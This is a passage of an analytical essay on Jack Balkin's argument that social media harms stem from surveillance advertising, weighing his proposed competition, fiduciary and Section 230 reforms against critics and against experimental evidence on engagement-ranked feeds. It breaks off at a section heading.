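# Jack Balkin's "To Reform Social Media, Reform Informational Capitalism": the argument and the evidence on platform business models

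## What Balkin argues about social media and advertising

Jack Balkin's *To Reform Social Media, Reform Informational Capitalism* is a book chapter about why social media harm public debate and what American law should do about it. Balkin, a constitutional law professor at Yale, posted a draft in September 2021. The final version is on pages 233 to 254 of Bollinger and Stone's *Social Media, Freedom of Speech, and the Future of our Democracy* (Oxford University Press, 2022), a collection on online hate speech, disinformation and incitement. Balkin attributes the harm to how a handful of companies organise online discussion and how they earn their money, and he thinks the law should address both. Many people who worry about these kinds of speech want courts to protect them less, but he thinks this is often the wrong remedy.

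Two American laws set the limits of the debate. The First Amendment to the Constitution forbids only government to abridge freedom of speech, so a private company may delete lawful posts that it dislikes. As the law professor Ashutosh Bhagwat explains in *Social Media as the New Gatekeepers* (2025), the amendment protects even hate speech and intentional lies, excluding only a few narrow categories such as obscenity and threats of violence. Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

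Informational capitalism, the phrase in Balkin's title, means an economy in which firms profit mainly by collecting, controlling and using data and information. Social media companies do this through surveillance advertising. They track what people do and use the data to help target the advertisements they sell. This practice is central to what Balkin, following the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, calls surveillance capitalism.

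### What social media are for

Balkin worked out his standard for judging social media in a 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "How to Regulate (and Not Regulate) Social Media". He starts from the public sphere, the practices and institutions through which ideas and opinions circulate. It becomes a digital public sphere when digital media dominate those practices. Most of what circulates there has little to do with government, and Balkin counts talk about sport, fashion and gossip as part of the public sphere.

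Balkin identifies three functions of social media. They let people take part in art, politics and culture, and they organise conversation so that people can find one another. They also curate public opinion by enforcing community standards, removing posts, and controlling how fast and how far a post travels. Much of this work is algorithmic curation, in which software chooses and orders what each user sees. Newspapers and broadcasters curated too, but mostly material that they or their contractors had produced, while social media curate material made by other people.

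Balkin argues that a social media company performs these functions well when it serves the three values that justify free speech. The first is political democracy, in which people help to form public opinion, the state responds to it, and the public knows something about the issues. The second is cultural democracy, the ability of ordinary people to shape the culture that shapes them. The third is the growth and spread of knowledge. Balkin avoids the familiar "marketplace of ideas" metaphor for this third value because he thinks that knowledge in modern societies depends more on disciplines and professions than on which ideas are most popular.

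Balkin argues that legal freedom to speak is necessary for a healthy public sphere but not enough. It also needs newspapers, universities and libraries that produce knowledge under professional norms, and the public has to trust them. This is a demanding standard, and a reader who thinks a public sphere is healthy whenever the state leaves speakers alone will not accept it. Balkin writes that the conspiracy outlet InfoWars aims to get its audience to trust nobody, and he uses it as a counterexample to the idea that more antagonistic voices always help.

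Balkin sees some benefits in digital media. In *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment* (2023), he judges that cultural democracy has fared best online because cultural, religious and sexual minorities can express their identities and find like-minded communities. He also cites a systematic review that concluded that digital media generally increase political knowledge but undermine trust in institutions.

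### How the money shapes the feed

Balkin's economic diagnosis begins with the trade he described in *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain*, a 2018 paper for the Hoover Institution. Users get free communication services in exchange for pervasive data collection, and the company sells advertisers access to those users. It earns more when users stay longer, because it can show them more advertisements, and when it knows more about them, because it can better predict what will influence them.

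So the company has reason to use engagement ranking, which orders a feed by how likely each item is to be clicked, answered, shared or watched. Balkin then claims that content that holds attention tends to be bad for public debate. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he says it is less likely to inform and more likely to be false, conspiratorial or incendiary, and to appeal to fear, envy and anger. He asserts this more than he documents it, although much of his argument depends on it. If the most engaging posts were mostly harmless, advertising income would still reward surveillance, but not falsehood.

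Moderation, by contrast, costs companies money. Moderating quickly and accurately for a huge population takes far more moderators than a company would like to pay for, and Balkin expects companies to delay. According to *Detoxifying Social Media*, a summary of the chapter in The Regulatory Review, he concludes that companies that do not bear the social costs of what they promote, such as political unrest and ethnic violence, will underinvest in any moderation that does not lead directly to profit.

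In an ordinary market, unhappy customers might correct this by leaving. Balkin thinks they cannot do this effectively here, because a few firms dominate and can keep their users without changing their moderation policies. This is in some tension with his observation in the 2020 essay that people already use several services at once and move between them as they age. Common ownership reduces the tension, because someone who leaves Facebook for Instagram is still using a Meta service. Balkin argues that large firms' need for data gives them a constant motive to buy applications that collect it in different ways.

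Advertising also harms journalism, and would do so even if every social media feed were harmless. Facebook and Google, which Balkin called a duopoly in digital advertising, drew away the revenue that had paid for newsgathering.

### The externality argument

These steps all rely on the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. In an invented example, advertising earns a company 0.01 cents for each second a user spends on a post. Post A holds a reader for 20 seconds and earns 0.2 cents. Post B, a lurid rumour, holds the same reader for 50 seconds and earns 0.5 cents, but it also does 0.4 cents' worth of harm to people who never see it. The company shows B because it earns more. Society would do better with A, which has a net value of 0.2 cents, compared with 0.1 cents for B after subtracting the harm. If the company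 had to pay for that harm, it would earn only 0.1 cents from B and would show A instead.

The sums are crude because they treat advertising income as the whole private value of a post. If the advertising rate were halved to 0.005 cents per second, A would earn 0.1 cents and B 0.25, so the company would still show B. The same is true at any positive rate, because fifty seconds earn more than twenty. A rule that only made advertising less lucrative would therefore reduce the company's income without changing its choice between these two posts. To change that choice, something would have to make the company take the outside harm into account or reward it for something other than time.

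A legislature also cannot simply charge the company 0.4 cents. If the rumour is false but lawful, the charge would penalise protected speech. Bhagwat makes this argument against a 2021 proposal by Senator Amy Klobuchar, which would have removed Section 230 protection from health misinformation that platforms promote by algorithm. He thinks it would probably violate the First Amendment, since it would push platforms to block speech that the government is not allowed to ban. Balkin's reforms would address the cost indirectly, through competition law, privacy and consumer protection law, and conditions on Section 230 immunity. The competition reforms include interoperability, which lets users of one service connect with users of another. Under the privacy and consumer protection reforms, companies would become "information fiduciaries" with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to the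 people whose data they collect.

One passage in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay complicates the case against advertising. Balkin writes that even perfectly competitive markets will produce too much harmful speech and too little valuable speech, whether the money comes from advertising, subscriptions or pay services. The reason is the same externality. A subscriber who loves lurid rumours will renew to read them, and the subscription price, like the advertiser's payment, won't cover the harm to outsiders. Valuable speech also benefits outsiders. A careful investigation of a city's water supply helps residents who never paid for it, so the market produces too few such investigations.

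Advertising, then, worsens a problem that it did not create. History supports this, since advertising also paid for much of the twentieth-century press. Balkin says that those media lacked modern data collection and behavioural targeting, and had stronger professional and economic reasons to be trustworthy. A ban on targeted advertising might therefore ease the problem without removing the underlying tendency, and a company that charged its users could still collect and sell their data. Balkin keeps returning to professional norms because, if no way of paying for speech produces the right incentives by itself, people inside the companies must sometimes act against the incentives they have.

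### Why he would leave speech doctrine mostly alone

American scholars have suggested several ways to make harmful speech easier to punish. Some would relax *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets government punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Others would revisit *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which requires public officials suing for defamation to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Others would remove First Amendment protection from false political speech or conspiracy theories, and some have long campaigned for hate speech laws closer to those of Europe and Canada.

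In the 2023 article, Balkin answers that most of this doctrine still works fairly well and that changing it treats "symptoms of informational capitalism rather than its underlying causes". He distinguishes old-school speech regulation, which targets speakers, from new-school regulation, which targets the owners of digital infrastructure. A successful defamation suit punishes one speaker but leaves in place the ranking system that spread the lie, so the next speaker who lies is still rewarded. The large platforms also already ban hate speech and other material that the First Amendment protects, so constitutional protection does not determine what appears in a feed.

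This last point seems stronger than the medical metaphor. Doctors often have good reason to treat symptoms, and a better market structure gives no redress to someone ruined by a viral lie. Balkin has shown that changes to speech doctrine would leave the business model untouched, but he hasn't shown that they would be useless.

Balkin traces the business models to legal conditions that the United States allowed: easy access to consumer data, weak or missing consumer protection rules, no significant digital privacy legislation, little oversight of the industry's structure as it developed, and lax antitrust enforcement. The chapter adds Section 230 to this list. According to The Regulatory Review, Balkin regards it as a regulatory subsidy because it spares platforms the cost of liability and repeated litigation. The list supports his view that surveillance advertising was not inevitable. It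 is weaker evidence that stricter law would have given the country a healthier public sphere, because permissive law also allowed the parts of the internet he admires to develop.

The changes Balkin wants in constitutional doctrine concern commercial speech, data privacy and telecommunications, where recent decisions might make it harder for Congress to regulate digital businesses. He expects the courts to do the opposite of what he wants. He predicts weaker protection for speakers in any case, because critics on the left and right are unhappy with parts of speech law, many of the Supreme Court's conservative justices appear ready to change some of it, and a generation is growing up under the stricter rules of private platforms. If courts also use the First Amendment to strike down privacy and competition laws, Balkin says the result will be "the worst of all possible worlds", with less protection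 for individuals' speech and more for companies' business models.

### Advertisers as a restraint

Balkin treats advertisers as the source of the pressure on platforms, while Sperry (2024), in *A Law & Economics Approach to Social Media Regulation*, argues that they also restrain platforms. Sperry's essay for the International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, describes social media as multi-sided platforms, businesses that serve different groups of customers and must keep all of them. Advertisers pay so that users can join free. A company that drives away users has nothing to sell to advertisers, and brand-conscious advertisers may not want to appear beside content they dislike. Platforms therefore have commercial reasons to restrict hate speech and misinformation, and they compete on how well they balance the interests of users and advertisers.

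What happened at Twitter, now X, gives this some support. After Elon Musk bought the company in the autumn of 2022, it cut the resources for moderation. Bhagwat reports that advertising revenue in April and May 2023 was 59 percent lower than a year earlier, almost certainly because of the takeover and the rise in hate speech and pornography that followed. The chief executive of Mondelez, which makes Oreos, said publicly that Mondelez had pulled advertisements because it worried they would appear near the wrong messages.

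But advertisers respond to harm to their brands, which is not the same as harm to the public. In the invented example, they would have to pay at least 60 percent less for each second spent on post B before the company lost its reason to prefer it. They may well do that for racial abuse or pornography, but it is harder to see why they would for a plausible rumour about a vaccine, which would not embarrass the brands advertised beside it. The Twitter case also shows that this restraint depends on the owner, since the company bore the loss for months after advertisers left. Sperry largely concedes the point, writing that advertisers may prefer engaging content even when it harms society, and that platforms could have too great an incentive to allow misinformation or hate speech.

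Sperry's larger argument is that an externality does not by itself justify regulation. He takes this from the economist Ronald Coase, who described a confectioner whose noisy machines disturb the doctor next door. Stopping the machines would harm the confectioner, so where the two cannot easily bargain, the burden should fall on whoever can avoid the harm more easily. For social media, Sperry thinks that is usually the user, who can scroll past a post, train the algorithm by ignoring it, or leave. Liability would also tempt platforms to delete too much, a danger that Balkin takes seriously too. This is a good argument about harms to the reader, but it hardly applies to the outsiders in Balkin's diagnosis, such as a man whose neighbours have read a false accusation against him, because he cannot prevent the harm by changing his own use of social media.

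### Whether platforms should be gatekeepers

Bhagwat objects mainly to the job Balkin wants platforms to do, though he directs his criticism at progressive critics in general, such as Klobuchar and Senator Elizabeth Warren. He reads them as wanting platforms to take over the role newspapers and television networks once had in deciding what the public would hear. He argues that the old gatekeepers owed their position to scarcity. Three networks dominated national television news, they sought the largest possible audience by sounding impartial, and people trusted them largely because they heard few other voices. Platforms have no such scarcity. Their staff are engineers without training in journalism or science, and Bhagwat thinks their record with expert advice is poor, citing the early labelling of the laboratory-leak theory of COVID-19 as misinformation. He also finds elite gatekeeping at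 odds with a free speech tradition in which the remedy for bad speech is more speech.

Bhagwat nearly agrees with Balkin about incentives. He says that platform algorithms favour relevance over truth because relevance increases engagement and profit. But he concludes that asking companies to act against their interests is futile, and he likens criticising them for maximising engagement to asking restaurants to serve food that customers will not enjoy. Balkin concludes instead that the law should change those interests. The restaurant comparison works only if any harm from the meal falls on the diner, whereas under the externality argument some of the harm from social media falls on others.

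Balkin's views on gatekeeping poorly match the position being criticized. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he says that platforms should keep their editorial rights and that government should not rush to regulate their moderation directly. He wants many curators with different norms, owned by different companies, and he objects to a "monoculture of content moderation" in which two or three firms set the rules for everyone. He and Bhagwat both reject control of public discourse by a small elite.

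Bhagwat's history still poses a problem for Balkin, who wants curators to be both numerous and widely trusted. If the public trusted Walter Cronkite, the CBS news anchor, mainly because it had few alternatives, each new curator makes broad trust harder to win. The Regulatory Review notes that Balkin accepts the risk of a more fragmented public sphere. His best answer to the problem of trust is that book publishers, film studios and newspapers once had different standards at the same time, which suggests that trust can rest on professional norms as well as on scarcity. But those institutions had decades to build their norms, before anyone could publish to millions for free.

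## The legal reforms he proposes and the objections to them

In his abstract of the chapter, Balkin argues that regulation should produce a more varied set of social media companies, so that no single one dominates the digital public sphere, and give at least the largest of them reasons to become trustworthy. Competition law would make it easier for unhappy users to leave, and privacy law would make exploiting the remaining users less profitable. Companies would also have to meet conditions to receive Section 230 immunity, which they now get automatically.

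### Competition law

Balkin wants competition law to produce many smaller companies with different communities and norms, which he calls "social media federalism". He also wants it to stop large companies from buying start-ups before they become rivals, and to separate functions that one firm now performs. Facebook and Google sell space beside their users' posts, as a television network sells airtime, but they also match advertisers with audiences, as an advertising agency does. Under a separation rule, one company might broker the advertisements while another delivered and moderated the posts. The moderating company would lose some of its power over the advertising market, but it would still want a large audience. If advertisers paid it by the second, it would still prefer the lurid rumour in the earlier example.

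Balkin doubts that existing antitrust law can achieve all his goals, because American courts read it as protecting consumer welfare, not democracy. He would add new statutes, noting that limits on media concentration have long served democratic aims. He might also relax antitrust rules so that news organisations could bargain collectively with platforms over advertising rates.

Balkin has several reasons for wanting many firms besides his objection to a single set of moderation rules. A government that wants to co-opt platforms would have to win over a dozen companies instead of one, and foreign agents who want to disrupt an election would have to get into a dozen systems. More companies might innovate more, and none would hold enough data to corner digital advertising. The election argument seems the weakest, since each small firm may have only a small security team.

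Guggenberger (2023) treats market power as more central to the problem than Balkin does. He argues that concentration raises the stakes of each decision to remove a post or ban a user, and that it causes many other problems. If one company dominates online video, a wrongly banned speaker loses most of the possible audience. If ten equal companies shared the market, the speaker would lose about a tenth. Balkin agrees that concentration matters but calls it only one part of the problem, because ten small Facebooks would each still practise surveillance capitalism. Balkin has the better argument here. Market power explains why moderation errors do so much damage but not why rumours hold attention, and a careful company might lower its standards if its rivals were gaining users with rumours. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, on antitrust, questions whether platforms are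 as free from competitive pressure over speech as reformers assume, and calls the reformers' assessments "largely instinctual".

Network effects make it hard for new companies to compete. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, so a newcomer has little to offer at first, even if its rules are better. The Regulatory Review reports that Balkin thinks government would need to require interoperability. Email already works this way, since people can write to one another whichever provider they use. Under a similar rule, someone could leave Facebook for a small network and keep in touch with friends who stayed.

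The chapter also proposes changing intellectual property law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, so that outside developers could combine information and features from several networks. *Digital Gatekeepers*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, explains that courts have used laws like the Act to let platforms control access to their websites much as landowners control access to land. Platforms have threatened and sued people who use their sites against their wishes, so a developer who builds a single inbox for five networks might be sued by each of them.

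A related remedy, middleware, would let users stay on their current platform while outside software filters or ranks its feed for them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2025), an essay on the Supreme Court case of that name, Balkin argues that governments could require platforms to let users subscribe to middleware. He thinks such a rule would be constitutional even though platforms have a First Amendment right to curate, because it would promote competition without favouring any content. A middleware company that charged a flat fee would earn nothing extra from longer visits, so it could rank accurate posts above rumours without losing revenue. But a company that sold advertisements would have the same incentive as the platform to prolong visits, and users who enjoy rumours could choose a service that supplied them.

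Interoperability and middleware both require platforms to share data with outsiders, who have misused it before. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, as Balkin recounts it, the data scientist Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz to get the data of about 300,000 Facebook users and of their friends, an estimated 87 million people. Kogan was working for a political consultancy that used the data to target advertisements. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin answers that platforms should have to give access only to applications that accept the same legal duties toward users as the platforms themselves, which makes the competition reforms depend on the privacy reforms.

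Balkin accepts the risk of fragmentation for the sake of variety and new methods of moderation. Interoperability would help people on different services reach one another, but two neighbours might still rarely see the same news if their services rank and remove posts by very different rules.

Some of Balkin's proposals appeal even to his critics. Bhagwat, for example, supports antitrust enforcement and a federal privacy law. Both reforms can be defended without relying on Balkin's account of what social media are for.

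### The duties of an information fiduciary

The privacy and consumer protection reforms would make surveillance advertising more expensive. According to The Regulatory Review, the chapter calls for clearer rules on how companies collect and use data and how they use algorithms to capture attention. Balkin developed the main legal idea, the information fiduciary, in other essays, including ones from 2018 and 2020.

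In the 2018 essay, Balkin argues against relying on users' consent. People cannot judge what they are giving away, because a seemingly harmless detail, such as typing speed, can reveal a great deal when combined with others. Data about one person also helps a company predict the behaviour of similar people who never consented. For these reasons, he thinks the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation relies too heavily on consent. He prefers the law's approach to doctors and lawyers. They know far more than their clients, who have to trust them, so the law makes them fiduciaries, people who must act in good faith toward those who depend on them. A digital company would owe narrower duties than a doctor does, but it would owe them regardless of its privacy policy.

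Suppose a platform infers from a man's late-night posts that he is trying to give up gambling, and an online casino pays to reach people like him. The duty of confidentiality would bar the platform from giving the casino his name or browsing record unless the casino accepted the same duties. The duty of care would bar it from storing the record insecurely or sharing it with a partner it had not properly vetted. The duty of loyalty would bar it from using its knowledge of his weakness to show him the casino's ad when he was most likely to give in.

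The duty of loyalty depends on what counts as manipulation. Balkin defines manipulation as influence that preys on people's emotional vulnerabilities and lack of knowledge, benefits the manipulator or its allies, and leaves the target worse off. The casino's advertisement meets this definition, but an advertisement for running shoes shown to a member of a running club does not. Balkin says that serving targeted advertisements is not in itself a breach. An expensive loan offered to someone short of money is harder to classify, because it might help the borrower or leave them worse off.

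Balkin also sees constitutional advantages in the model. The law can forbid a doctor to reveal a secret that a stranger who overheard it could publish, and he argues that the First Amendment allows similar rules for companies that collect personal data. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, he adds that police would need a warrant to get data from an information fiduciary, because users could reasonably expect the company not to betray them.

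The fiduciary duties do less to address false and hateful speech. Companies owe them to the people whose data they collect, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay says the model is not meant to change content moderation directly. If a platform shows a reader a rumour about a neighbour and the reader enjoys it, the platform may have served that reader loyally. The rumour still harms the neighbour, who has no obvious remedy under fiduciary law unless the platform also misused the neighbour's data. This reform therefore addresses Balkin's complaint about surveillance better than his complaint about externalities.

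### Khan and Pozen's objections

The best-known critique is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and the Columbia law professor David Pozen. They agree that dominant platforms need regulation but fear that the fiduciary idea encourages complacency about the platforms' power. In *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019), a post on Balkin's blog, Pozen called the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair".

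One of Khan and Pozen's objections comes from company law. In *Symposium*, a summary of their critique, they point out that the directors of a company such as Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. A less addictive site would show fewer advertisements, so what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, and they expect directors to have divided loyalties. In their full article, they predict that unless legislators reform company law, shareholders' interests would come first and the duties to users would be limited to what is compatible with those interests.

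Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that this objection confuses the company with its directors. The company would owe duties to users under Balkin's proposal, while its directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders under the law of Delaware, where the relevant companies are incorporated. Directors may pursue profit only within the law, so if the law required Facebook to be loyal to users, its directors could not disregard that duty to make more money. Courts also rarely second-guess directors who say that a decision serves shareholders in the long run.

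Tuch's best example is Goldman Sachs, which manages more than a trillion dollars for customers. It owes those customers fiduciary duties, while its directors owe duties to shareholders. When the online retailer eToys sued Goldman over its handling of eToys' initial public offering, the court held that the bank owed eToys fiduciary duties and saw no conflict with the duties of Goldman's directors. Balkin, too, says his model is fully consistent with duties to shareholders. This answers the legal objection. Directors must also see that the company obeys safety and environmental laws, even though those laws cost shareholders money.

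Khan and Pozen's objection about advertising is harder to dismiss. They argue that Facebook will have little reason to put users first while advertisers are its only paying customers, and Balkin opposes a ban on targeted advertising. Khan and Pozen add that, unlike a doctor, who needs a patient's secrets to provide treatment, a social network doesn't need to track people across the internet to connect them. Surveys suggest that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know that it collects data to classify their interests.

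Tuch answers that strong selfish incentives are often the reason for imposing fiduciary duties, but he concedes that advocates have not said how strict the duties would be. In many professions, clients can waive a fiduciary's duties by informed consent. If users could do the same with a click, platforms might operate much as before. If they could not, particularly strict duties might force companies to give up some income, which Tuch thinks could be a good result. Balkin predicts that the model would transform business practices, but he also says that targeted advertising may continue. Both could happen if courts enforced a firm rule against manipulation. Until someone writes that rule, Khan and Pozen's objection still applies to any weak version of the proposal.

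Finally, they fear that fiduciary legislation would use up political support that might otherwise have gone to breaking up the largest companies or ending their business model. Balkin replies that the fiduciary model is no substitute for antitrust, and that antitrust alone might not improve privacy and could even worsen it. He is right that the reforms can coexist in law, but this does not show that legislators would pass both.

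Some evidence supports the worry. Pozen notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, sounded supportive of the idea, which a company might do if it expected something worse. In the 2018 essay, Balkin also describes a bargain he proposed with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, in which Congress would override state regulation for companies that agreed to become fiduciaries. A weak federal duty could then displace a strong state privacy law. Balkin could avoid this problem by dropping the override, since the rest of his theory doesn't depend on it.

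### Conditions on Section 230 immunity

Balkin wants to keep Section 230 but attach conditions to it. He thinks free speech requires some immunity for platforms, though less than the statute gives. The rest is a subsidy, so government can ask for something in return. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* he sets three conditions: a company must accept fiduciary duties, allow interoperability with applications that also accept them, and let regulators inspect its algorithms when enforcing competition, privacy and consumer protection law. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay he also suggests transparency and due process obligations to users, independent inspectors to audit moderation, and incentives to hire more moderators.

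Balkin would not simply abolish the immunity, because he expects "collateral censorship", in which a company that faces liability for other people's speech removes too much of it. Suppose someone complains that a user's post is defamatory. The company's lawyers estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50,000, an expected cost of $50. The post brings in half a cent, so the company deletes it, even though it is almost certainly lawful.

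In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Balkin makes an exception for paid advertisements. Platforms would face distributor liability, under which they would be immune until someone notified them that an advertisement was unlawful, and would then risk liability if they didn't remove it within a set time. Balkin would apply the same rule to some privacy violations, such as sexual images posted without the subject's consent. He expects platforms to be less likely to remove lawful advertisements than lawful posts, because they seek out advertisements and profit from them. If the complaint in the example concerned a $10,000 campaign, the company would have good reason to spend an hour checking it before giving up the money. The argument is weaker for a local shop's $20 advertisement, which the company might delete as readily as the post.

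The rule would cover both political and commercial advertisements, so nobody would have to tell them apart. It would be more lenient than the law for printed advertisements, which holds publishers liable even without notice. Balkin developed it partly in response to Facebook, which in early 2020 removed political advertisements that lied about polling times but left up others that it knew were false. He suspects that the company wanted to please politicians who might otherwise regulate it. His rule would reach only some of the false advertisements that Facebook left up, because many political lies are lawful.

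Monteiro (2026) objects to the wider approach of regulating platforms through procedural and reporting requirements. He argues that such rules address how platforms govern speech but not who governs it, so they "capitulate to platform rule". This is a fair criticism of audits and appeals, which can make a company's decisions more careful but leave every decision with the company. It applies less to interoperability, which would let users take their conversations to a service with different rules.

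Transparency rules also have a legal weakness. Writing about *Moody v. NetChoice*, Balkin observes that newspapers do not normally have to justify their editorial choices to the state. If platforms make similar choices, it is not clear why government may demand explanations from them. He thinks the better reason for such rules is fairness to users, whom platforms should not govern arbitrarily.

### Why he combines the reforms and rejects public ownership

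In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Balkin argues that all three tools are needed because each leaves some problems unsolved. Antitrust alone could replace one Facebook with twelve that all track their users, while privacy law alone could restrain the tracking but leave a few companies in charge of public discussion. He says that without competition law, government would have to regulate more heavily in other ways.

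Heavy regulation could protect the large companies it is meant to challenge. If the new duties cost each company $5 million a year, Meta could easily pay, but a start-up with ten employees might never open. In the 2018 essay, Balkin suggests that Congress might apply fiduciary duties only to larger sites. This would help new companies but leave their users with less protection, and small operations can also harm users, as Kogan's quiz did.

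Balkin rejects state-run social media mainly because the First Amendment would bind it. A private platform can ban hate speech or expel an abusive user, but a government platform usually could not. He compares it to a public park, where a court could not bar someone from ever speaking again because they had once defamed another person. People who want political lies removed would thus get less of what they want from a government platform. The state would also acquire a huge store of personal data, which it could use for surveillance and propaganda. The 2018 essay considers a more modest version, in which government would provide only a basic messaging system and private groups would offer moderation on top, much as middleware would. Balkin thinks this might solve the moderation problem, but he doubts that security agencies would leave the data alone.

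Balkin is less hostile to treating private platforms as public utilities, though he doubts that it would work. Utility law usually aims to secure fair prices, universal access and reliable service, but social media are already free, and the companies that run them want more users. A rule that stopped platforms from discriminating between speakers would also prevent them from moderating. Balkin does want neutrality from broadband companies and other basic internet services, and he would let payment companies refuse business only if it is illegal.

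Balkin thinks the best argument for a utility model is that it would change the platforms' business model. Platforms would charge a monthly fee, give up targeted advertisements and accept strict limits on data collection. He welcomes a few subscription services as an option for people who want more privacy, but he thinks turning every large platform into a utility would mean accepting the dominance of a few firms as permanent.

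*From Private Bads to Public Goods*, an essay on adapting utility regulation to information platforms, proposes a rule that avoids part of this objection. It would forbid any essential communications infrastructure to rely on surveillance or targeted advertising. Legislators could apply the rule to twenty companies as easily as to two, so it need not entrench the existing ones. Balkin also objects that a ban on targeted advertising would raise serious First Amendment problems. He asserts this in his 2018 essay without developing it, although it is his main reason for choosing fiduciary duties over the simpler rule.

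## What experiments show about feeds, advertising and harm

Balkin's diagnosis contains four causal claims: harmful content earns attention and advertising income; engagement ranking therefore promotes it; the resulting feed changes how people think and feel about public affairs; and a company that earned its money differently would do less harm. Balkin argues for these claims without testing them. Researchers have now tested the first three on real users, but not the fourth.

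Many of these experiments rely on browser extensions, small programs participants install that can record or rearrange what a website shows them. Extensions let researchers work without a platform's permission. But as *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains, the method reaches only people who install the software and allows only changes that can be made from outside the platform. It also misses phone apps, where most social media use takes place.

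### Does harmful content earn attention and money?

The best evidence comes from Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install an extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from 391 of them, chosen at random. Software scored each post or comment by the estimated share of raters who would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and the extension hid those that scored above 0.3. Over six weeks it hid about 7 percent of what these users would have seen. The researchers did not tell participants what the extension was hiding.

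The users with cleaner feeds spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a 9 percent drop) and saw 2.3 fewer advertisements there (a 27 percent drop). Their time on YouTube fell by 7 percent. Their time on Twitter did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and the 6 percent drop in advertisements there was only marginally significant. The researchers counted any advertisements that the extension had hidden, so the declines in advertisements came from people scrolling less. They estimated that Facebook and Twitter together lost about $440 in revenue across all the study's users. Jiménez-Durán's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025) connects the result to the platforms' reliance on advertising.

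A second experiment, in an online survey of 4,120 people, suggests why this happens. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing by doing so. There were also signs that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though not to read a profane one. People may therefore be drawn into arguments they would rather not have seen.

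Two other results are relevant to the externality argument. Treated users' own posts became 30 percent less toxic on Facebook and 25 percent less toxic on Twitter, so hostility spreads to people who never saw the original posts. Treated users also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media, which gives some support to the worry that more competition would hurt careful companies.

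Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also report figures that weaken Sperry's argument that advertisers restrain platforms. The price of a thousand ad views on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Musk's takeover, but rose to $2.23 in 2024. These prices give little sign that advertisers penalized the company for long, though they do not show how much advertising it sold.

The experiment is better evidence about rudeness than about falsehood, because a calm, well-written lie about a vaccine would have passed through the filter. The sample was also small. Under a stricter statistical method that accounts for each person's behavior being similar from day to day, the fall in overall engagement remains significant at the 5 percent level only on Facebook.

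### Does engagement ranking promote it?

A post may attract attention because people follow accounts that write such posts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) wanted to separate the effect of the ranking from that of users' own choices. They compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One held the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the other held the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

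The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility toward the reader's political opponents. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings ordinarily vary; researchers usually call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about those opponents.

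Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Bhagwat's comparison with restaurants therefore fits Twitter's feed as a whole better than it fits the feed's political tweets.

Asking users what they want would not fully solve the problem either. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by these stated preferences, anger and partisan hostility fell, mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. Users who chose their own middleware might end up with a similar feed, which would be more pleasant for them but would not help the people under attack.

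The audit captured only ten tweets per feed at one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The chronological feed was also an imperfect baseline because the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed and what authors wrote.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They compared each person's ranking of basic values, such as caring and tradition, with the values expressed in posts. People's values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at -0.15 with those the algorithm was more likely to promote, on a scale from -1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The mismatch with the algorithm was much larger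 for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication Republicans' values slightly matched those it promoted.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost what agrees with their values, but they also reply to argue, and X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A ranking system could plausibly count irritated replies as signs of interest in this way. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the data on individuals' likes, reposts and replies came from only 149 people and nobody varied the weights.

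The evidence on falsehood is less favourable to Balkin. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the normal ranked feed to a chronological one during the 2020 election. Uncivil content fell on Facebook, as Balkin would expect, but untrustworthy content rose on both platforms. Meta's ranking therefore seems to have reduced untrustworthy content relative to a chronological feed. The most likely reason is that the ranking did more than pursue engagement. If so, a rule that only required chronological feeds could make misinformation worse.

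### Does the feed change attitudes?

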